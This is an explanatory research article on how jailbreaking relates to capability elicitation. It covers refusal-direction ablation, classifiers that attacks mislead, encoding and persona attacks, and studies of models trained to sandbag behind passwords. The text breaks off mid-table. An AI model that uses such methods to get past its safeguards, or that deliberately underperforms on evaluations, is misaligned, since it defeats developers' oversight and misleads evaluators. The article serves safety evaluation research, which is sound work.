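# How jailbreaking relates to capability elicitation in large language models

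## What jailbreaking and capability elicitation are

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece. A jailbreak is an input, or a change to the model itself, that gets the model to answer requests its developer meant it to refuse. Capability elicitation is the set of methods testers use to raise a model's score on a test towards the best the model can do. Attackers use jailbreaks, and so do the "red teams" that developers and governments employ to find weaknesses before attackers do. Evaluators do most elicitation, because they need to know what a model could do for a skilled user, and a badly chosen prompt can mislead them about that.

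Jailbreaking and capability elicitation have different aims, but both use much the same tools to bring out behaviour that a plain request does not. Researchers also use the vocabulary of one to describe the other. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), an early and still widely cited explanation of why jailbreaks work, says that these attacks "aim to elicit unsafe capabilities".

### How a model comes to hold behaviour it rarely shows

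Training happens in two stages. In pretraining, the developer runs a neural network over an enormous body of text and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, at each point to make the word that actually came next slightly more probable. The text is of every kind, including chemistry lectures, wrong homework, forum quarrels, and translations by professionals and beginners. The network learns to continue all of it, and the kind of continuation it produces depends on what the text so far resembles.

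In post-training, which follows pretraining, the developer trains the model on instructions paired with good replies, and then on judgements, from people or other models, about which of several replies is better. For some requests the preferred reply is a refusal, in which the model declines the task whether or not it could do it. Post-training uses far less text than pretraining, and the text is less varied. Its objective may also keep the model close to its starting point. Wei and colleagues give the example of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model for following instructions, whose training objective includes a penalty for drifting from the pretrained model's predictions.

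Post-training therefore makes some behaviours more likely and others rarer, but no step in it reliably removes the rare ones. A behaviour can survive at such low probability that it appears once in hundreds of replies, or survive only under inputs unlike anything in the post-training data. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) cites a growing body of work in which techniques meant to make models harmless, or to remove dangerous knowledge, only hid the capability. Models can also fail to show an ability for reasons other than safety training. The paper cites a finding that some models gave worse answers, without refusing, to users who introduced themselves as uneducated.

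### Capability and the score that stands in for it

Greenblatt and colleagues distinguish exhibiting a capability from possessing one, using the example of translating single words from French to English. A model exhibits the capability if it translates well with the prompt in use, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would make it translate well. Asking the model to imitate a professional translator counts as reasonable, but pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt does not, because the prompt would then supply the ability being tested.

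Suppose a model is given a bare list of 100 French words and translates 60 correctly. Its measured capability, the score under one particular set of conditions, is 60%. An evaluator who then asks for a professional translator's work and adds a few solved examples is doing capability elicitation. Suppose this raises the score to 85%. The model's capability is what it can do under the best conditions that someone could practically arrange. If that is 90%, the elicitation gap, the difference between capability and measured capability, has fallen from 30 points to 5. A jailbreak can be just as harmless. For example, a cookery publisher trains its assistant to decline every question that is not about food, and a user gets it to summarize a football match by putting the question inside a story about a chef.

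"Practically arrange" can cover different amounts of effort. Greenblatt and colleagues don't count a model as possessing an ability that only further training could bring out, while most evaluators of dangerous abilities want to include such abilities. The evaluation organisation METR (2024) asks for a score that reflects what a plausible amount of later improvement would make accessible. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) bases the amount of effort on what a motivated bad actor would invest, but acknowledges that there is no clear boundary, since some further improvement is always possible. Capability is therefore not observed directly, and an elicited score is a lower bound on it. As *The Elicitation Game* notes, people have sometimes found abilities in a model long after its release.

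In *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, the safety research group Redwood Research treats elicitation as a procedure for putting an upper bound on how well a model might perform in a given deployment. The procedure works only if the testers are at least as skilled as the people they stand in for. A score means little without an account of how it was elicited. In *Frontier Lag*, an audit of thousands of published evaluations, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) argue that a capability claim without such an account is really a claim about a test configuration.

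### The model's refusal and the external classifier

Two barriers may block a forbidden request. One is the model's own refusal, which post-training put into the same weights that hold its abilities. The other is an external classifier, a separate model that blocks harmful requests or answers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a layered version in which checks that use little compute screen all the traffic, and checks that use more examine only what the first ones flag. The classifier evaluates each answer together with the conversation around it, since an answer can look harmless on its own. Some of the checks use the main model's internal activations, so the two barriers can share some computation but still produce separate decisions.

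Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 is an example of the outer barrier. Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Anthropic lifted the safeguards in some areas for Mythos 5, which it offered to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. When Fable 5's safeguards catch a query on certain topics, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. Anyone testing Fable 5 on those topics through the public service would therefore sometimes be scoring Opus 4.8.

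A jailbreak can get past a classifier without changing the main model's behaviour. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the strongest attack studied works by misleading the classifier while leaving the question unaltered for the main model to answer. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a newer classifier in Fable 5 blocks one jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. That figure measures the classifier's performance, not whether the main model would have refused or how well it would have answered.

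### Five families of technique

People can get different behaviour from a model by changing its input, sampling more outputs, or, if they have access to the weights, changing the model itself. Most of what attackers and evaluators do falls into five families of technique, and both groups use all five.

Rewording the prompt is the most common method. Many jailbreaks set up a role or a fictional scene, like the professional translator in the example above. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) observes that these jailbreaks draw on an ability to adopt roles that some developers train on purpose. Zhu and colleagues used rewording both to jailbreak models and to elicit their capabilities in a single experiment. They applied 28 jailbreaks to Claude models and, independently, ten general prompting strategies, such as an expert persona or a round of self-criticism, to get the most accurate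 answers out of the jailbroken model. No strategy was best for more than a fifth of the jailbreaks, so they ran all ten and kept the highest score.

Examples in the prompt rely on in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from worked cases without any change to its weights. Wei and colleagues tested one such attack that also asked for an unusual output format. OpenAI's GPT-4 answered 53% of the harmful prompts, and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 answered none. In work on elicitation, *The Elicitation Game* found that examples worked moderately well at recovering abilities that the researchers had deliberately hidden.

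A model's outputs are sampled randomly, so an attempt that fails once may succeed when repeated. Evaluators write pass@k for the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records pass@5 results in developers' tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026) applies pass@k to jailbreaks, using 128 attempts to find behaviours that a model is capable of but rarely shows.

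Fine-tuning, which is further training on a small, chosen set of data, can undo safety training with very few examples. It can also bring back a hidden ability, and Greenblatt and colleagues often needed only one good demonstration to do this on tasks with long answers. They caution that, in both uses, it is not always clear whether fine-tuning an ordinary model has uncovered a behaviour or taught it again.

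The last family edits activations, the intermediate numbers that a network computes as it processes text. Researchers can largely stop a model from refusing by removing one direction in its activations, called the refusal direction. But *The Elicitation Game* found that activation steering was ineffective at recovering hidden abilities, which suggests that jailbreaking and capability elicitation may work through different mechanisms even when they use the same techniques.

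### The 2023 account of why jailbreaks work

Wei and colleagues tested 30 jailbreak methods on Claude v1.3, GPT-4 and the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo. Their main set contained 32 harmful prompts from the developers' own red-teaming, and they labeled each reply by hand as a refusal, an on-topic answer or unclear. They proposed two reasons why jailbreaks work.

The first is competing objectives. Post-training rewards a model for following instructions and for refusing harmful ones, while pretraining favours fluent continuation of the existing text. An attacker can write a prompt so that refusing would break a harmless instruction or be an unlikely continuation. Wei and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-4 with 32 prompts, comparing attacks with altered versions of them. An attack that constrained how the reply opened succeeded on 22% of prompts, but on only 6% when they substituted a neutral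 opening. Another attack, which ruled out the usual forms of refusal, succeeded on 25% of prompts and on none when they inverted its rules. These differences amount to only five and eight prompts, and the evidence for the mechanism is indirect because the developers kept the models' weights private.

Mismatched generalisation is the other cause. Pretraining covers much more ground than safety training, so a model can understand some inputs that it never learned to refuse. The clearest case is a request in a standard text encoding that looks like gibberish to a person. GPT-4 answered 34% of the harmful prompts encoded this way. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 3%, and 91% of its replies were unclear, because it could not read the encoding. It also failed on harmless encoded requests.

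This second cause ties jailbreaks to capability because the attack works only on a model that can decode the message. The weaker model seemed safe only because it lacked that skill. Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models would have more abilities for attackers to exploit, and that safety mechanisms would have to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. This also applies to external classifiers, which must be able to read an encoding to flag what it hides. Three years later, Zhu and colleagues found the same pattern within one model family, where Claude Opus 4.5 decoded ciphers that the smaller Haiku 4.5 could not. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests the hypothesis that mismatched generalisation applies to newer training methods, by combining attacks that a model resists individually.

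However, Wei and colleagues' 2023 experiments did not score the quality or accuracy of answers. They counted an answer as a success if it was on topic, and reported only an impression that the answers often seemed informative. Their success rates therefore measure whether a model answers, not how well it can answer.

### Three positions

On the first position, jailbreaking is elicitation applied to a behaviour that the developer has forbidden, and refusal is one more reason why a model scores below its ability. METR's guidelines fit this view. They class ethical refusals as "spurious" failures because a little fine-tuning will probably remove them. A software bug that cuts off the task instructions is in the same group, while missing expertise counts as a "real" failure. METR called these categories informed guesses and had not tested them. If this position is right, methods that work well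 for one task should work well for the other, and success at both should grow in the same way with more examples or attempts.

The second position is that a jailbreak removes a separate block and adds nothing to the ability behind it. In *Willing but Unable*, Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026) edited three sizes of one coding model to remove refusal, then gave each a security-related rewriting task. Refusals fell to zero or nearly zero in all three, but the smallest model succeeded only 25–48% of the time, against 88–97% for the largest. They concluded that removing refusal frees existing ability but does not create new ability. The study covers one task and one model family, and the largest model had refused every prompt before the edit, so there is no earlier success rate for comparison. A stricter test would look for a dissociation, in which removing refusal raises the attempt rate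 (the share of questions the model tries to answer) without changing conditional accuracy (the share of attempted questions it gets right). The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for AI developers makes a similar distinction. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, covers elicitation in one appendix and testing safeguards against jailbreaks in another.

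The third position is that jailbreaking and elicitation share routes of access but overcome different obstacles. On this view, elicitation also removes a specific obstacle, such as an unhelpful prompt or sandbagging, which is performing below one's ability on a test, by design or through training. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) worked with models that a red team had trained to underperform on chosen tests. Further training against refusals did not restore the missing performance, but training on a single correct demonstration of the test did. Both methods are fine-tuning, so the choice of tool cannot explain the difference. Redwood Research gives a reason to expect it. An aversion to harm probably shows up across many tasks, so general training towards a helpful-only model, one that does not refuse, will remove it. Sandbagging may be confined to the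 few tests that matter most, where general training can miss it. If this position is right, success depends on whether the method suits the obstacle, and a method that can remove several obstacles at once gives little information about which of them was in the way.

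## How refusal, hidden ability and missing ability give the same score

The three positions disagree about what keeps a model below its best score. The score alone cannot settle the matter, because a test that marks refusals as wrong multiplies two quantities together:

score = attempt rate × conditional accuracy

Suppose a model answers 40% of the questions and gets 75% of those right. Its score is 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30. A jailbreak then gets it to answer everything but lowers its accuracy to 50%, so the new score is 1.0 × 0.50 = 0.50. This is 20 points higher than before, but 25 points below what the model would score if it answered every question as accurately as the original 40%. In this example, any jailbreak that ends refusals raises the score as long as accuracy stays above 30%, so an attack could cut the model's accuracy by more than half and still look like successful elicitation.

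In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured attempt rate and accuracy separately, using harmless questions that they had got models to refuse. In one test, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 93% of arithmetic problems reworded to mention weapons and crime. Two jailbreaks got answers in over 99% of cases, but accuracy under the various attacks fell by up to 26%. They counted a reply as an answer only if it was in the required format, so a garbled reply lowered the attempt rate, not the accuracy.

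Ordinary elicitation can also raise a model's score by getting it to attempt more questions. On *SafeLawBench* (2025), a multiple-choice test of legal knowledge related to safety, worked examples in the prompt raised some models' scores by reducing refusals.

Even the format of a test can suppress refusal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova et al., 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on a standard set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Without the answer options, the model refused about 10% of the time over ten attempts per question. With the options and an instruction to reply with a single letter, it almost never refused, even on questions it usually refused in open form. The instruction mattered more than the options. On 154 of the usually refused questions, adding the instruction cut the probability of a typical refusal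 opening from about 0.5 to about 0.05. An ordinary exam instruction therefore had the effect of a jailbreak, and a multiple-choice score of this kind is close to the model's accuracy conditional on answering.

### Three models that score 30

Imagine three models that each get 30 out of 100 maths problems right. The problems ask for a number, so guessing adds almost nothing.

Suppose three models each get 30 of 100 problems right. Model A refuses 60 and gets 30 of the other 40 right. Model B answers all 100, but it was trained to imitate a weaker model and would otherwise get 75 right. Taylor and colleagues built a model like this by training Llama 3.3 70B to reproduce the answers of the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B unless a password was present. Model C also answers all 100, but it never learned the material.

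| Model | Score now | Refusals removed | One correct demonstration | Long teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, which refuses | 30 | 75 | 30 to 75 | 75 or more |
| B, which imitates a weaker model | 30 | 30 | About 75 | 75 or more |
| C, which lacks the knowledge | 30 | 30 | 30 to 40 | Rises with the amount taught |

Removing refusals should change only A's score. The prediction for B agrees with what Taylor and colleagues found, but they note that earlier studies did restore hidden abilities by training against refusals. Those studies often used training data much closer to the test, so the training may have worked partly by demonstrating the task.

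Training on one correct demonstration should restore B. Its effect on A is harder to predict, because a worked answer is also an example of not refusing. C should gain a little. Taylor and colleagues found that two ordinary models with no hidden ability each gained 10 points on a test after training on one demonstration. A small rise is therefore weak evidence of hidden ability.

Long training can bring all three models to the same high score, so we can't tell from the final score which models had the ability at the start. How quickly the score rises is more informative. B's score should jump after very little training, while C's should rise only as the training covers more of the material.

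Running more tests of the same kind would not separate the models either. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that many separate measurements should estimate an ability better than one benchmark can. Averaging does reduce errors that differ from test to test, such as mislabelled answers. But if a model refuses biology questions on every biology test, the refusals lower every score, and averaging does not remove that error.

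### Whether the refused questions are harder

The prediction of 75 for model A assumes the questions it refused are no harder than those it answered. If A would get a share q of the refused questions right, its score without refusals is 30 + 60q. With q = 0.75 the score is 75, and with q = 0 it stays at 30, which makes A indistinguishable from C.

With q = 1/3 the score is 50. Conditional accuracy then falls from 75% to 50% because the model is now attempting harder questions, even though the jailbreak did no damage. The example of the damaging jailbreak has the same figures. To tell the two cases apart, an experimenter has to know how well the model does on the full set without refusals. Nikolić and colleagues get this baseline by testing each model before they make it refuse.

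Epifantsev and colleagues tested this assumption directly. They grouped the hazardous-knowledge questions by how often a model refused them when asked in open-ended form, then compared its multiple-choice accuracy across the groups. Accuracy was roughly flat, and in several subject areas the model did as well or better on the questions it usually refused. This supports the prediction for A, but only for two small models on one benchmark, and one of those models, Qwen3-8B, refused only about 1% of the time. The test also measures whether a model can recognise the right answer among four, which is easier than producing it.

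The assumption is less safe when a model declines because it does not know the answer. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found that these refusals and safety refusals are partly distinct inside models. Adding the direction for either kind to a model's activations generally increased refusals, and the choice of direction affected the reason the model gave. Refusals for lack of knowledge should fall mostly on hard questions. *SafeLawBench* reports that models refused often and were less accurate in its broad category of legal rights and obligations, although the refusals themselves may account for some of the lower accuracy. An evaluator who pools both kinds of refusal and assumes 75% accuracy on all of them will overestimate the model's ability.

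### Single and double dissociation

Neuropsychologists face a similar problem, since patients can fail the same test for different reasons, and one of the tools they use is the dissociation. In a single dissociation, damage to one part of the brain impairs one function and spares another. A double dissociation adds a second kind of damage with the opposite effect. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* gives the standard example, in which lesions in Broca's area impair speech production and lesions in Wernicke's area impair speech comprehension. A single dissociation is weaker evidence that two functions are separate, because one task may be harder and so show the effects of any mild damage first.

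For a language model, a double dissociation would need one intervention that raises only the attempt rate and another that raises only conditional accuracy. Epifantsev and colleagues report a single dissociation. Removing the refusal direction from Llama's activations made the model less likely to refuse open questions, but barely changed which letter it chose on multiple-choice ones. The separation is less clear in models that write out long reasoning before answering. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that the same operation typically reduced their performance on harmless reasoning tests by 5–30%.

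A double dissociation rules out only explanations in which a single quantity drives both measures and neither measure ever falls when that quantity rises. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* gives the argument. Suppose such a quantity, p, drives two measures, C and D. If C is higher in the second condition than in the first, p must have risen, but if D is lower, p must have fallen. Both cannot be true, so no such quantity explains the results.

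For jailbreaks, p could be how "unlocked" a model is, with the attempt rate as C and conditional accuracy as D. If an attack raises the attempt rate but lowers accuracy on the same questions, then more unlocking does not always improve both. A single quantity could still explain this result if its effect is more complicated, for example if unlocking improves accuracy up to a point and then harms it.

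The argument also requires knowing which direction counts as improvement on each measure. When this is unknown, researchers can look for a stronger pattern called reversed association, in which the measures change in the same direction between some conditions and in opposite directions between others. Kadlec and van Rooij describe this pattern as sufficient to infer at least two processes. Attempt rate and accuracy have obvious directions, so the simpler pattern is enough here.

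Two processes need not mean two systems. In *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* (2003), Chater gives the example of one person who is allergic to prawns and another who is allergic to peanuts, though the same digestive system handles both foods, apart from small chemical differences. A double dissociation can also come from back-up strategies. Healthy people use their legs and right hand both to pick fruit and to write on a blackboard. Someone with an injured right hand can still pick fruit with the left but cannot write on the blackboard, while someone with injured legs can write sitting down but cannot pick fruit.

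Simulations give similar results. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* describes systematic damage to a simple electrical system and concludes that double dissociations typically do not reveal a system's real parts. *Dissociating visuo-spatial and verbal working memory* reproduces a double dissociation using a memory model without separate verbal and spatial modules.

Refusing a question and answering it probably also use most of the same network, since both depend on understanding the question. A dissociation between them would therefore be poor evidence for two self-contained modules. It could still be good evidence against a particular theory, since, as Chater points out, even a single dissociation is informative if a whole class of theories cannot reproduce it.

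### An experiment with both obstacles in one model

Researchers can install an obstacle in a language model, copy the model and try a different remedy on each copy, which they can't do with patients. The cleanest test of the three positions would install two obstacles at once.

Researchers could take a model that gets 75% of a large set of maths problems right and train it to imitate a weaker model that gets 30% right, except when a password is present. They would also train it to refuse 60% of the problems, chosen by a topic unrelated to difficulty. Without the password, it would then score 0.4 × 0.30 = 12%. They would test two remedies, one for refusal, such as removing the refusal direction, and one for the hidden ability, such as supplying the password. They would apply neither remedy, each alone, and both together.

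| Remedy | If jailbreaking is elicitation by the same mechanism | If refusal is a separate block | If the routes are shared but the obstacles differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| For refusal only | Attempts and accuracy both rise, towards 75% | 1.0 × 0.30 = 30% | 30% with a narrow method, up to 75% with a broad one |
| For hidden ability only | Attempts and accuracy both rise, towards 75% | 0.4 × 0.75 = 30% | 30% with a narrow method, up to 75% with a broad one |
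| Both | 75%, little more than with either alone | 1.0 × 0.75 = 75% | 75% |

If refusal is a separate block, either remedy alone gives a score of 30%, so the researchers would have to record the attempt rate and conditional accuracy separately to see what had changed. Each remedy alone adds 18 points, while the two together add 63, because each multiplies the score by 2.5. The larger combined gain doesn't mean that the remedies strengthen each other.

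Telling the last two columns apart requires more than one method for each remedy. A password unlocks only the hidden ability, whereas fine-tuning on correct answers to the refused problems trains the model both to answer and to answer well. If refusal is a separate block, a jailbreak should leave conditional accuracy at 30% whatever the method. If the obstacles differ but some methods remove both, this fine-tuning should also raise conditional accuracy. A defender of the separate-block position could reply that such fine-tuning combines two remedies, and the disagreement would then be mostly about words. In its weak form, the claim that jailbreaking is elicitation means only that refusal is one of several causes of a low score. This form predicts the same results as the last column, so the experiment tests only the stronger claim of a common mechanism.

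The design needs controls. Copies with only one obstacle would show whether each obstacle works as intended, and an unaltered copy would show how much damage the remedies do. A model that never learned the maths would show how much of it the remedies teach. The answers should be free-form, because an instruction to reply with one letter could be enough to stop the model from refusing.

No published study appears to have run this experiment, but its two halves have been done separately. Nikolić and colleagues trained refusals on checkable questions, and Taylor and colleagues trained a model to hide its ability. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) came closest in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*. They added circuit-breaking to password-locked models. Circuit-breaking is a defence originally meant to stop jailbreaks by pushing a model's internal activations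 away from their normal values. Editing activations recovered 99% of the missing accuracy when the password lock was the only obstacle, but none of it once they had added the second defence. Fine-tuning recovered at most 19%. The password still brought the ability back, so the ability had not been lost. In a companion study, *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) restored full accuracy by replaying the internal state that the password produces, without putting the password in the test prompt.

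These studies differ from the proposed experiment because circuit-breaking disrupts the model's answers instead of making it decline, and a single password disables both defences. But they do expose a weakness in the predictions, which multiply the two quantities and so assume that neither obstacle interferes with the remedy for the other. In the layered models, the second defence interfered with the remedy for the first.

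### Competence, performance and help

Whether model A "can" solve 75 problems also depends on what "can" means. Cognitive scientists, following the linguist Noam Chomsky, distinguish competence from performance. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. For example, a student without competence can perform well by cheating, and one who knows the material can perform badly because of panic.

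Models A and B are like the student who panics. Millière and Rathkopf describe several things that can mask a language model's competence. One is interference, where a network has learned a working method but a separate process interrupts it. Trained refusal fits this description. Interference can't explain Model C's score, because Model C has no working method to interrupt.

Some researchers doubt that the distinction applies to language models. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) quotes the linguist Roni Katzir's view that when these models fail, "it is their competence that is at fault". The paper itself suggests that competence lies in the probabilities a model assigns to text, and performance in its answers to prompts. Katzir's view is hard to apply to model A if a change of wording gets correct answers from it. Experiments on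 much simpler systems also provide evidence of competence without performance. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained small image generators on coloured shapes. They could produce combinations absent from the training data by intervening on the models' internal representations well before they could do so with ordinary prompts.

The opposite mistake is to credit a model with an ability that came from the elicitation method. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) warns that it is often unclear whether a method revealed an ability or created it, and that a model may learn the ability from a well-designed prompt.

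One way to judge whether help revealed an ability or supplied it is to check how much of the answer the help contains. The activation edit that Le and colleagues used writes the same values for every question, so it carries no information about any particular answer. If accuracy rises from 30% to 75% after an edit like this, the knowledge was already in the model. By contrast, Taylor and colleagues found that one demonstration of a noughts-and-crosses game brought most models close to a perfect score. The computer opponent always responded in the same way, so the models could win by repeating the moves they had been shown, which makes the score very weak evidence of skill at the game.

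Most help falls between these extremes. A useful check is to give the same help to a model known to lack the ability, such as model C. If model C gains as much as model B, the help probably taught the material. The 10-point gains in ordinary models show roughly how much of a rise to discount.

When a model succeeds only with a tool, whether it has the ability depends on which ability is in question. Millière and Rathkopf discuss letter puzzles that test reasoning by analogy. Language models did worse when researchers scrambled the alphabet, and one explanation is that the scrambled version requires counting, which the models did poorly without a tool for running code. The tool removes an irrelevant obstacle if the claim is that a model can reason by analogy, but if the claim is that it can solve the puzzles unaided, the tool did the counting, which is part of the task.

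## What a jailbreak changes inside the model

Researchers who have a model's weights can record what it computes while it refuses a request, change one part of that computation, and see whether the refusal stops. They can also give the model ordinary tests before and after the change, which separates refusal from ability more directly than a single score does.

### Finding and removing the refusal direction

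A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token it holds a long list of numbers, called the activation, and each layer of the network adds to these numbers. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each list, so each list is a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. Many researchers suspect that models represent concepts such as truth or sentiment as directions in this space.

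Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a direction of this kind for refusal. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model and recorded the activations at the tokens just after the user's text. These tokens belong to the chat template, the fixed text that marks where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. The refusal direction is the difference between two averages:

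r = mean activation on harmful prompts − mean activation on harmless prompts

Each combination of layer and token position gives a different candidate for r. Arditi and colleagues tested every candidate on a separate set of prompts. They kept the one that best stopped refusals when they removed it and best caused refusals when they added it, while changing little else.

To remove the direction, they first scaled r to length 1 and then replaced every activation x with a new one:

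x' = x − r(r·x)

The term r·x, found by multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results, measures how far x points along r. Subtracting that amount of r leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. In two dimensions, with r = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (2, 1), r·x is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. The new activation is (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along r. Arditi and colleagues did this at every layer and every token so that later layers could not put the direction back.

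"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" tested 13 open models from five families, with between 1.8 and 72 billion weights. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions, but removing a single direction from their internal activations sharply reduced refusals. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

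The edit did not remove every refusal. On another set of 159 harmful requests, the edited Llama 2 7B complied 79.9% of the time without a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation). With Llama 2's default system prompt, which includes safety guidelines, it complied only 22.6% of the time. For Llama 2 70B, the rates were 62.9% and 4.4%, while the Qwen models complied at about the same rate either way. At least in Llama 2, instructions in the prompt can bring refusals back after the edit.

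### Test scores before and after the edit

The edit uses no examples of harmful answers, so it can't teach a model the harmful content it then produces. The edit could still damage the model, so Arditi and colleagues ran four standard tests: MMLU (academic subjects), ARC (school science), GSM8K (school maths problems) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). These are the scores before and after the edit for the largest model in each family.

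| Model | MMLU | ARC | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 51.7 → 51.8 | 51.5 → 51.7 | 32.0 → 31.3 | 47.1 → 44.7 |
| Yi 34B | 74.9 → 73.5 | 64.9 → 65.6 | 65.0 → 65.5 | 55.4 → 51.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | 63.0 → 63.1 | 65.4 → 65.2 | 53.0 → 54.5 | 52.8 → 51.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 79.9 → 79.8 | 71.8 → 71.5 | 91.2 → 90.8 | 61.8 → 59.5 |
| Qwen 72B | 77.2 → 76.5 | 67.6 → 67.2 | 75.5 → 76.3 | 56.4 → 55.0 |

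On MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, no score changed by more than 1.5 points. TruthfulQA scores fell in all five models, by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Arditi and colleagues point out that the benchmark covers misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which are close to the subjects that models learn to refuse.

The four tests consist mostly of harmless questions the models would have answered anyway. They show that the edit did little harm to accuracy on permitted tasks, but they don't measure accuracy on questions the models used to refuse. The finding may not extend to models that reason at length before answering, since the same edit did more damage to those.

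Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*, tested a more specific ability: theory of mind, or working out what others believe, want or intend. They removed the refusal direction from Llama 3 8B and two Gemma 2 models, then compared scores on three theory-of-mind tests. The scores changed by +2.4, −4.2 and +0.8 points, and MMLU rose by 2.1, but none of these changes was statistically significant. The only significant change was on a group of questions with six nested levels of mental states, of the form "Anna thinks that Ben believes that…". Removing the refusal direction therefore seems to have left the ability intact, although the 4.2-point fall was close to significant (p = 0.063).

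The same edit had a large effect on other answers. On a scale from 0 to 10, the edited models rated the minds of robots and other technology about 2.1 points higher and those of animals 1.6 higher. They also claimed more consciousness and agency for themselves. About 99% of responses were valid both before and after the edit, so it changed the content of answers, not how often the models answered. Removing the refusal direction therefore affects more than refusals, and an evaluator who removes it before a test may also shift the answers on any topic that safety training has touched.

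### Recognising harm and refusing

Arditi and colleagues named the direction for its effect and acknowledged that it might represent something else, such as harm or danger. Their method leaves this open because models usually refuse the harmful prompts and accept the harmless ones, so the two averages differ in both harmfulness and refusal. Epifantsev and colleagues instead compared prompts that a model refused with prompts it did not refuse, which ties the direction more closely to behaviour.

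In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) used cases where a model refuses a harmless instruction or accepts a harmful one. They had noticed that models refuse harmful instructions much less often when the template tokens after the instruction are missing, which suggested that refusal forms at those tokens. They therefore compared activations at the last token of the instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt.

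Activations at the end of the instruction grouped by harmfulness, even when the model went on to accept a harmful instruction or refuse a harmless one. Activations at the end of the prompt grouped instead by whether the model accepted or refused the instruction.

Subtracting the averages at the end of the instruction gives a harmfulness direction. Zhao and colleagues report that in Llama 2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction is only about 0.1, where 1 means the directions are identical and 0 means they are at right angles. Adding either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so we can't tell from refusals alone that the two have different functions.

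To tell the harmfulness and refusal directions apart, Zhao and colleagues followed each instruction with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". The model normally answers "No" for a harmless instruction, such as a request for a cake recipe. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", as if the model now classed the request as harmful. Adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

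In an online discussion of this experiment, a commenter objected that "No" is an answer to the question, not a refusal. Zhao and colleagues replied that the direction may work at a shallow level, by making words that mean refusal more likely. This fits their example of a harmful request, where the right reply is "Certainly" but adding the refusal direction produced "No". A stronger refusal signal could therefore lower a model's accuracy on a yes-or-no test without causing any refusals, and the scorer would count the errors as lack of ability.

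Zhao and colleagues also found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions had little effect on its harmfulness signal. They used this signal to build a detector of harmful prompts. On jailbreaks that rely on persuasion, the detector was 75% accurate with Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for the external classifier Llama Guard 3. So at least some jailbreaks leave the harmfulness signal in place but stop it from triggering a refusal.

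Restoring the harmfulness signal only partly repairs that link. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) studied an attack that supplies the opening of the model's reply. Restoring the signal brought back refusal more often than a random change of the same size, by 34 percentage points in one model and 17 in the other. The random change accounted for between a third and a half of the total effect. Replacing the whole activation restored refusal in 100% of cases, but so did a replacement taken from harmless prompts. Without such controls, researchers can mistake general disruption of the model for a repaired safety mechanism.

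### Which signal each class of attack suppresses

*HARC* (Chua, Wu et al., 2026) measured both signals during successful attacks on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, once as the model read the prompt and once as it wrote its reply. The study used one attack from each of three classes.

| Class of attack | Harmfulness signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt | Both signals during the reply |
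|---|---|---|---|
| Persona framing | Present | Suppressed | Strong |
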